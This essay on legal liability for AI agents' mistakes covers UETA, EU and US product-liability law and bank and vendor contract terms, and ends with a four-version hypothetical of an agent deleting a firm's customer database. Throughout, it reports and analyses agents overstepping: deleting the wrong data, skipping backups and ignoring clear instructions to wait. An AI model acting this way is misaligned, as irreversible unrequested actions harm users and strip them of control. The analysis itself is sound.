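Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every American state except New York, who bears a loss can already depend on whether the system gave people a chance to fix their mistakes. The act's term *electronic agent* means a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, so it covers ordinary web shops as well as AI models.

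Section 10 applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose a customer tells a supplier's AI assistant to "order 12", meaning 12 bottles, and the assistant orders 12 boxes. The customer can cancel the effect of the order if the assistant provided no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also, on learning of it:

1. promptly tell the supplier about the error and that they did not intend the order;
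2. take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the supplier asks;
3. not have used the goods or gained any benefit from them.

The supplier can't remove this right in its terms of service. The drafters wanted to give businesses a reason to build in safeguards, and the section does that. A supplier whose assistant replies "That is 12 boxes, or 144 bottles. Shall I order them?" avoids both the section's penalty and most of the mistakes.

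The section covers only errors an individual makes with another party's system, which leaves gaps that matter for AI agents. If a customer's own agent misreads "order 12" and buys 12 boxes from a shop's website, the customer made no error in dealing with the shop, and the shop may have shown the agent an adequate confirmation page. Elsewhere, the Act treats the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. Other law, such as the law of mistake, would have to decide the case.

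Section 10's test also depends only on whether the system gave people an opportunity to correct the error, even if they could not be expected to use it. A supplier might therefore satisfy the test with a sixtieth identical prompt that hardly anybody reads. Section 10 also undoes transactions without compensating anyone for harm, so it does not help a colleague whose branch is gone.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

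The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a product-liability law from 1985, comes closer to covering the branch case but falls just short. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A person generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline have to use its existing law.

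The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text sent for signature, imposes no-fault liability. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that the company was careless. Software counts as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and the recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. If a defective model inside another company's harness causes damage, both companies can be liable, and the injured person may then claim the full amount from either. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

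A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, regardless of what a particular buyer hoped for. Courts consider the product's presentation, the needs of its intended users and its reasonably foreseeable use, among other circumstances. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning in the manual about unclear requests would not cure the defect in an agent that should have asked for clarification. A product is not defective merely because a better one came out later.

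The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have had courts consider "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product", but the final article omits the word "misuse". Recital 31 restores much of it by counting as foreseeable use any misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behavior of a machine's user who loses concentration. Recital 46 includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but can't override its articles, so a manufacturer has slightly more room to argue than it would have had under the proposal.

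The change hardly matters for a vaguely worded request, because making such requests is ordinary use of an agent. It could matter for a user who switched off the prompts. A court would have to decide whether switching them off was unreasonable, which might depend on how many needless prompts the product had shown.

Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. One example in the recitals is a person who negligently failed to install an update. Carelessness by a third party does not reduce the company's liability.

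The compensation a court awards can depend on whose files the agent deleted, even when the instruction and the design are the same. Suppose two flatmates share a computer, and one asks an agent to delete "the old photo album", but the agent deletes the other flatmate's album. If a court finds the agent defective, the flatmate who lost the photos can recover in full, because the person who typed the careless request was a third party. If the agent had deleted the typist's own photos, the court could have reduced the award.

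**Which losses qualify.** Only natural persons have a claim, and only for some kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Burst pipes at home after an agent turned off the heating | Yes, as damage to property |
| Family photos with no other copy | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Family photos restored free of charge from a backup | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
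| Files used partly for work | No |
| A company's database | No |
| Money sent to the wrong person | No, if the only harm is financial |

The rule for data is stricter than the rule for objects. A laptop used for both work and personal purposes is covered, but a file used for both is not. The 2022 proposal would have covered such files, since it excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes. According to the recitals, the narrower rule is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

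These exclusions cover almost every incident of the kind that reaches the news. The colleague's branch is work data, as were Baude's syllabus and the PocketOS database. An agent that pays someone $30 instead of requesting it causes *pure economic loss*, which does not by itself create liability under the directive. Claimants can still use contract law or other national liability rules, which the directive does not affect.

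For losses that do qualify, the directive makes it easier to sue over an AI system. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent would presumably include its logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. This second presumption fits an agent that deletes photos when asked to rename them better than one that chooses the wrong album of two, because the latter followed one possible reading of the request.

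A further presumption may help in the harder case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works inside. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that would be difficult after so many published tests of agents that guess.

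### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover ordinary fault-based claims under national law, which the first would not reach. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

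The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, a case where nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

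Neither side's example quite fits. The Product Liability Directive already covers cases like an exploding charger or a defective agent that destroys someone's private photos. The AI Act sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, but it does not provide compensation for people's losses. Neither law covers the loss of work data or money. The withdrawn directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove in such cases, but only where national law already allowed a claim. It might have given the programmer's colleague a better chance, though success would have been far from certain.

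### Design defects in American law

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in many American states follow this test. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and California allows either approach.

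Under the alternative-design test, the claimant would describe a specific change, such as a list of matching branches with their authors or a 30-day trash folder. The court would then weigh the harm the change would have prevented against its cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. The rule for when an agent should ask before acting rests on a similar comparison. If a maker could reasonably have built a safer product, it normally can't defend a dangerous design by pointing to a warning.

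Misuse usually defeats a claim if the maker could not have foreseen it, but not otherwise. If the claimant was careless, most states reduce the award in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault, and many award nothing if that share is more than half. A few states still bar a negligence claim if the claimant was at fault at all.

Product liability applies only to products, and courts have not agreed on whether software is one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court considered a program that estimated whether defendants would commit crimes if released before trial. It held that the program was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was intangible and not sold commercially. In 2023, the judge in the federal litigation over social media and teenagers examined the apps feature by feature, without deciding whether each app as a whole was a product. In *Garcia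 v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app that a boy had used heavily before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

The Florida approach suits an agent that deletes things, because a claimant would be complaining about a feature of the software, such as a missing pause or an overly broad permission, rather than anything the model said. But the ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts, and the parties later agreed to settle. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by two US senators in September 2025, would class AI systems as products nationwide.

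Winning that point might not help the programmer, because product-liability law in the United States mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. Under the *economic loss rule*, people with purely financial losses usually have to rely on contract, and courts differ on whether lost data counts as damaged property. In America, as in Europe, product-liability law is weakest for the sort of loss AI agents most often cause, so who bears that loss depends more on the contract.

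### How contracts move the loss

Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, a customer who lets an AI agent use the bank's systems is responsible for errors from the agent's "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions". The customer is also responsible if the agent does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it".

Like the sugar case, the first part makes the person who gave an unclear order bear the consequences. The second part goes further than the older law. A principal is generally not bound by a human agent's unauthorized act, unless the principal gave others reason to believe the agent had authority or accepted the act afterwards. Under JPMorgan's clause, a customer who told an AI agent "don't pay anyone until I confirm" is responsible to the bank if the agent pays someone anyway, however clearly the customer worded the instruction.

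The bank can reasonably argue that the customer, rather than the bank, should bear the loss. It sees a login and a payment order, so it could not have known what the customer told the agent to do. It also neither chose nor built the agent, whereas the customer gave the agent access. The clause still leaves the customer free to pursue the company that made the agent, if that company's terms allow it.

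It is uncertain how much the clause achieves, because the same page preserves the bank's duties under applicable law, including the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The Act limits what a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transfer, to $50 if they report promptly after a card or code is lost, and a contract can't waive that limit. But the Act's definition of an unauthorized transfer, which Congress wrote in 1978 without AI agents in mind, covers transfers by another *person* without authority and generally excludes anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access. Treating an AI agent as a person doesn't obviously help the customer, because the customer gave it access, and neither does treating it as a tool, because then the customer arguably made the transfer.

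In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was also blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts. It still supports data sharing that customers authorize through open-banking providers, according to Hong (2026) in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. On purchases in shops, TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports a remark by Mike Lozanoff, the bank's head of merchant services, that it is unclear who has to put things right if an agent buys something the customer didn't ask for.

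Other banks have taken similar positions. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in effect since 24 November, lets the bank treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports similar warnings from two more large banks. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether such policies are unfair.

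Companies that sell AI features write similar clauses about their own products, where they cannot make the bank's argument. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms in which Docker, a maker of software tools, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, whether or not it was "authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". The customer must also defend Docker against claims by outsiders. Splunk, a data-analysis company, apparently accepts more liability. By PromptArmor's reading, it remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, while customers must review and approve what the AI does. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such changes, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but Docker's disclaimer is broad even as quoted.

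The device procedure requires a maker that foresees an error to deal with it, whereas Docker's clause lets a company foresee an error, do nothing about it and still owe the customer nothing, unless a court refuses to enforce the clause. Even contracts without such wording often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid. If an agent costs $20 a month and the cap is one year's fees, a customer who loses $10,000 worth of work can recover at most $240 under the contract.

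Under the EU's directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or reduce its liability to an injured person, though this rule applies only to losses the directive covers. A contract also binds only the parties to it, so if the colleague never accepted the agent's terms of service, a clause in them can't take away any claim the colleague has against the company. But the colleague and the programmer probably have the same employer, which will bear the loss and may have signed the terms itself.

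### Why the user should pay

Only the user knows what they want, and they can often say it easily. A programmer, for example, can type a branch's full name in two seconds. If a company makes its agent ask more questions, every customer has to answer them, including careful ones who already typed the full name. Leaving the loss with the person who chose the words encourages clearer instructions, and courts applied this rule between people for well over a century.

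Users also know what is at stake. Two customers may pay the same $20 a month, one for help with a hobby and the other to run an agent on a database worth $2 million. If the supplier had to cover every loss in full, the hobbyist's subscription would help to insure the database. Contract law addressed a similar problem in *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), where a carrier was late delivering a broken mill shaft needed as the pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft. A customer with unusually valuable files can tell the supplier, buy insurance or keep a backup.

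Users who expect full compensation from the company have less reason to take precautions. This argument is most persuasive for backups, because they protect against disk failures and theft as well as damage by agents, and only the user or the user's employer can decide which files to back up.

The argument is weaker when applied to the wording of instructions. People leave things out without noticing, so the threat of a loss does little to prevent omissions. Vaught presumably had every reason to pick the right drug and still picked the wrong one. The argument also fails when the AI disobeys a clear instruction. Yue's order to wait was already clear, so a rule that rewards clear wording would not have helped her.

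### Why the companies should pay

Legal economists often recommend placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, an idea that Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). When many users make the same kind of mistake, that party is usually the company that writes the harness.

Suppose a coding agent has two million users, and 500 of them a year permanently lose work worth $10,000 each because the agent guessed wrong. The losses come to $5 million a year, or $2.50 per user. A confirmation step that prevents them would cost the company $1 million a year, including business lost from customers it annoys, so it is clearly worth adding. But if users bear the losses, the company would spend $1 million and gain only goodwill. Each user also has little reason to push for the change or compare agents over an expected loss of $2.50. If the company has to pay for the losses,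 adding the step saves it $4 million a year.

Customers can't easily reward a safer product, because they can't tell which product is safer before they buy. Few know that the same model oversteps far more often in one harness than in another. The company can learn this from its logs, and after an accident it also holds much of the evidence.

The companies can also spread the losses that remain. Justice Roger Traynor made this argument in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a waitress was hurt by an exploding bottle. Traynor wrote that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and pass the cost on to the public in its prices. In the example above, $2.50 a year from each user would compensate everyone who lost work. A company that advertises its agent as something users can talk to like a colleague also has little ground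 to blame them for instructing it that way.

Company lawyers would reply that full liability would make agents too cautious. If a company pays for wrong deletions but not for wasted time, its agent will ask too many questions, and users will start clicking through them without reading. This is a real problem, but more with badly designed liability than with liability itself. A company can avoid much of its liability by making deletions recoverable, which doesn't require asking the user anything. The burden on small companies is harder to dismiss. One bad week could bankrupt a start-up and leave it unable to compensate anyone, while a large developer's insurer could easily cover the same losses.

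Usually the company could have added a pause and the user could have kept a backup, but both arguments rest on the assumption that only one side can prevent the loss. If either one always pays, the other has too little reason to take care. In a 1973 article, the economist John Prather Brown showed that a rule under which the injurer pays unless the victim was careless can give both an incentive to take care, provided courts set the standard of care correctly. The EU's directive works roughly like this when it reduces compensation because the injured person was at fault.

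A court that expects users to read every permission prompt from an AI agent would find most people careless, judging by Anthropic's study of such prompts. Companies could then escape most claims by adding prompts that nobody reads. A better standard would expect users to do only what ordinary people manage in practice, such as reading one specific, well-timed question or keeping a copy of their most important work. Under that standard, a company would have to show that its safeguard works on real people before it could blame a user for ignoring it.

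## One deletion judged in four versions

The same loss can be mostly the user's fault or mostly the design's, depending on what the user typed and which safeguards were on. Suppose an employee of a small firm tells an AI agent to "clear out the old test database", and the agent permanently deletes customer records worth $100,000 to the firm. The firm bought the agent from a deployer, which wrote the harness for a model supplied by a separate developer.

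The firm has two databases with "test" in their names. The first, customers-test, began as a trial in 2021, but the firm later moved its real customer records into it and never changed the name. The firm uses those records once a year, to send renewal letters. The second, orders-test, dates from 2024 and holds only made-up orders. The employee wants to delete orders-test. Nobody has opened either database for months. The firm doesn't notice that the customer records are missing until 19 days after the deletion.

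The case is invented, but its databases behave like those of a widely used service, the Relational Database Service from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

### What deletion does to a managed database

*Deletion protection* is a setting that blocks deletion until someone switches it off. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, it is on by default for databases customers create in the web console. The firm created its databases with a script, so they never had it. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) says the block applies to commands from programs as well as to the console. However, an agent with permission to change settings could switch it off first. Google's competing service has a similar weakness. Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* says that changing the setting takes no extra permissions, and that the setting does not stop anyone from deleting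 a backup.

A person who deletes an AWS database in the console has to type "delete me" to confirm. An agent that deletes it with a command only has to give the database's exact name and choose what happens to the backups.

AWS's reference page for the *DeleteDBInstance* command describes one safe default and one risky one. AWS makes a final copy of the database, called a *snapshot*, unless the command skips it. But AWS deletes the automated backups immediately unless the command keeps them. The sample command on the page skips the snapshot, and so does the agent in this case.

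Keeping the automated backups would not have saved the firm. AWS's *Backup retention period* gives a default of one day for a database created by command and seven days for one created in the console, with a maximum of 35. Automated backups kept after a database is deleted still expire on that schedule, so AWS's *Retaining automated backups* strongly recommends taking a final snapshot too. Manual snapshots survive the deletion, but the firm had none. AWS support can sometimes recover a database for up to six days after its deletion, but the firm calls on day 19.

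"Clear out" is also ambiguous about the action, because it could mean emptying the database instead of deleting it. An emptied database keeps its automated backups, and AWS can restore it to any second within the retention period, according to AWS's *Backing up and restoring your Amazon RDS DB instance*. With the default retention period of one day, the firm would have had to notice by the next morning. Still, the agent chose the more drastic reading as well as the wrong database.

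### Putting numbers on the risk

To apply the rule for asking, the investigator has to ignore the fact that this database turned out to be valuable. Suppose one in 100 databases with "test" in the name holds records worth $100,000 and the rest hold nothing of value. Deleting one of these databases then costs $1,000 on average. A question costs $1, as before. Keeping a final snapshot of a small database for 30 days costs, say, 50 cents.

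### Version one: two databases fit

The agent lists the firm's databases, finds two with "test" in the name, and deletes customers-test because it is older. The employee's wording, like the programmer's branch request, is both normal use and a use error.

At even odds of picking correctly, guessing had an expected loss of $500, while asking cost $1. Even odds are generous, given how often the agents in UnderSpecBench picked a wrong object when the target was vaguest. The agent also had an easy question to ask. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently as the intent became vaguer or the stakes rose. They explain that an agent with an unclear target can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, but an agent with a vague intent has nothing concrete to ask about.

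This is mainly a design failure. The deployer could have made the harness list both databases with their dates and contents and wait for a choice. Ji and colleagues similarly recommend requiring a set of confirmation details before any irreversible or broad action.

### Version two: the agent deletes a database nobody named

The employee types "Delete orders-test", and the agent deletes customers-test. The log shows that the model copied the wrong database name from an outdated settings file. No reading of the request covers this, so the agent malfunctioned and the employee made no error. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports a similar real accident, in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

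Asking the employee which resource to delete would add little, because the request already names it. AWS requires the exact name in every deletion command, so the harness can compare that name with the one in the request and stop if they differ. This check costs less than a cent. In UnderSpecBench, 9.6% of actions on a uniquely named target hit something else, and at that rate the expected loss would be $96. Even if a current model errs a hundred times less often, the check would save 96 cents on average.

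### Version three: the employee names the wrong database

The employee confuses the two databases and types "Delete customers-test". Only one database has that name, the name suggests that it is disposable, and it has been idle for months. The agent deletes it, as the employee asked.

A maker can foresee that users will sometimes name the wrong thing, but the agent had no way to detect this instance. Suppose the mistake happens once in 1,000 deletions, for an expected loss of $1 per deletion. Testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If users caught the mistake at a prompt equally often, the prompt would save 14 cents per deletion and cost a dollar. The snapshot would save nearly the whole dollar and cost 50 cents.

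The wrong deletion is therefore operator error. The permanent loss is partly a design fault, because the agent overrode AWS's safe default and the harness let it, but the fault is smaller than in the first two versions.

### Version four: the employee had switched off the safeguards

This time the firm created its databases in the console, so deletion protection was on. A month before the accident, the employee turned it off and also set the agent to run without prompts or questions. The harness first displayed a warning that customers-test held 4,000 customer records, that no other copy existed and that the agent would be able to delete it without asking. The employee typed the database's name to continue. The employee later made the same request as in version one, to "clear out the old test database", and the agent made the same guess.

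The employee deliberately switched off the safeguards against the product's advice, but that does not settle whether this was abnormal use. The harness could have provided a further control by keeping a snapshot whatever the settings. That control counts as part of the interface if the interface includes the product's logic, as it does in the FDA's revised definition. Switching off the safeguards would have been abnormal use if the warning had also offered to keep a snapshot and the employee had refused.

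The firm should still bear most of the loss. A court dividing a loss looks at how careless each party was, and the employee had read a warning about this database.

| Step | One: two fit | Two: another deleted | Three: wrong name | Four: safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident | Ambiguous instruction | Broken instruction | Wrong instruction | Disabled safeguard, then ambiguous instruction |
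| Foreseeable? | Yes, on all four criteria | Yes, as a failure of the agent | The kind of error, yes; this instance could not be detected | Switching off prompts, yes; doing so after this warning, less so |
| Expected loss against a question | $500 against $1 | $96, but comparing names costs under a cent | $1, of which a $1 question saves $0.14 | $500 against $1, but the employee had refused questions |
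| Best control and who could apply it | Snapshot, plus a choice between the two; deployer | Snapshot, plus a comparison of names; deployer | Snapshot; deployer or firm | Snapshot that no setting turns off; deployer |
| Verdict | Design failure, with a contributing use error | Design failure, no operator error | Operator error, with a lesser design fault | Mainly operator error; not yet abnormal use |
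| What should change | Harness asks when two objects fit an irreversible request | Harness blocks mismatched names; developer investigates the model | Harness keeps deleted databases for 30 days | Same, and the firm limits who can remove protection |

### Dividing the $100,000

Suppose the firm sues the deployer and the developer in an American court that divides losses by comparative fault. Suppose also that the court treats lost data as property damage and that no contract caps the claim. The last two assumptions favor the firm, and in practice at least one of them would often be false. The firm and its employee count as one party here, because an employer is normally legally responsible for its employees' mistakes at work.

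A reasonable division for version one might look like this. Every percentage is a judgment, and no formula produces it.

| Party and conduct | Share | Amount | Reason for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: vague wording | 10% | $10,000 | The product invites people to write this way |
| Firm: no copy, misleading name | 20% | $20,000 | Only the firm knew that these records were real |
| Deployer: no pause, no snapshot | 45% | $45,000 | It could have prevented the loss cheaply for every customer |
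| Developer: model guessed and skipped the snapshot | 25% | $25,000 | The model saw both candidates, but the developer did not control the harness |

AWS has no share of the blame because its service did what its documentation describes. Someone could argue that AWS deserves a few percent for deleting the backups by default.

The shares in versions two to four are also judgments. In version two, the firm no longer bears the 10% for wording, and the developer's share rises because the model did not follow a clear instruction. In version three, the employee's wrong name is the main cause, and the companies are responsible only for making the deletion permanent. In version four, the deployer did more to prevent the loss, so its share is smaller still.

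| Version | Firm | Deployer | Developer | Firm recovers, pure comparative fault | Firm recovers, modified comparative fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 45% | 25% | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Two | 20% | 40% | 40% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Three | 75% | 15% | 10% | $25,000 | $0 |
| Four | 85% | 10% | 5% | $15,000 | $0 |

According to Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence Laws*, about a dozen states use the pure rule, which only reduces the award, and more than 30 use a modified rule, which bars the claim once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018) lists four states, plus the District of Columbia with some exceptions, that still bar claimants who were even slightly at fault. The firm would get nothing for negligence there in any version.

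Under the modified rule, a debatable judgment can decide whether the firm recovers anything. Someone who thinks that every business should back up its own records could fairly move 20 points of fault from the deployer to the firm in version one, which would put the firm at exactly 50%. The firm would then recover $50,000 in a state with a 51% bar and nothing in a state with a 50% bar. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026).

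A defendant may also be unable to pay its share. If the deployer is a start-up that goes bankrupt, some states would make the developer cover the deployer's $45,000, and others would leave the firm without that money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a volume on dividing liability among multiple defendants.

### Why EU product liability gives the firm nothing

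The firm could not claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive in any version, even if the agent was plainly defective, because it is a company and used the data for business. A self-employed bookkeeper with the same database could not claim for it either, because business use alone rules out a claim.

The firm's customers are natural persons, but the firm used their names and addresses for its business, so the customers probably have no claim either. The answer is less clear if the firm had stored something of the customers' own, such as family photos for printing. Article 6 of the directive (Council of the EU, 2024) does not specify whose purposes count, so a court would have to decide whether a customer's private photos are professional data because a business holds them.

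### Changing one fact at a time

| Changed fact | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness had kept a snapshot | Holds | Holds | Changes to operator error alone | Changes to abnormal use |
| The agent had already asked two questions that day | Holds, unless they were about this deletion | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The employee was a novice | Holds | Holds | Holds | Changes if the warning was too technical |

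**A backup existed.** If the harness had kept the final snapshot, the firm could have restored it as a new database. AWS's *Restoring to a DB instance* says customers can use the restored database as soon as its status is "available", while the rest of the data loads in the background. AWS re:Post's *Reducing Your RTO* warns that the database can be very slow until loading finishes. It estimates that a database on basic storage takes about 20 minutes to reach full speed for 100 GB and about three hours for 1 TB, if someone runs a program that forces the data to load.

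Suppose the restoration costs $500 in staff time. The average cost of a wrong deletion then falls from $1,000 to $5, since only one test database in 100 is worth restoring. In version one, guessing loses $2.50 on average, so the agent should still have asked. Version two remains a malfunction, however small the loss. In version three, the deployer has done what it reasonably could, and only the employee's error remains. In version four, the employee's decision to switch off the safeguards now counts as abnormal use, because the deployer had no obvious control left to add.

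Each party's share of the fault depends on who made the backup. If the firm had made its own snapshot and the harness had kept none, the loss would be just as small, but the deployer's design would be no better. The firm's share in version one would fall from 30% to about 13%, because it would no longer be at fault for having no copy.

The agent had already asked two questions about other tasks, but that doesn't excuse its guess in version one. A third question would have cost about a dollar, and the employee would probably have read it. Two is also far fewer than the 50 or more prompts after which testers in Anthropic's study rarely refused. For the same reason, two questions that day would be a poor excuse for the employee to switch off the safeguards in version four. Sixty needless questions would be a better excuse, and would shift part of the loss back to the deployer.

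The verdict on version one would change if both questions had been about this deletion. If the agent had listed the two databases with their dates each time, and the employee had answered "the old one, just do it", the employee would have missed two real chances to prevent the loss, since customers-test is the older database. The firm's share would probably exceed half.

**The employee was a novice.** A deployer that sells to small firms should expect users who have never managed a database, so the employee's inexperience makes the failure to ask a question in version one harder to defend. It doesn't affect version two, where the instruction was clear. In version three, naming the wrong database is still an operator error, and the firm still bears its 75%. But within the firm, much of the responsibility moves from the employee to whoever gave a novice the power to delete customer records.

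In version four, the judgment depends on how clearly the warning explains the risk. A novice who reads that the agent could delete 4,000 customer records without asking understands that risk. One who reads only "Disable deletion protection for this instance?" may not, in which case the decision would count as a use error and the unclear warning as a design fault.
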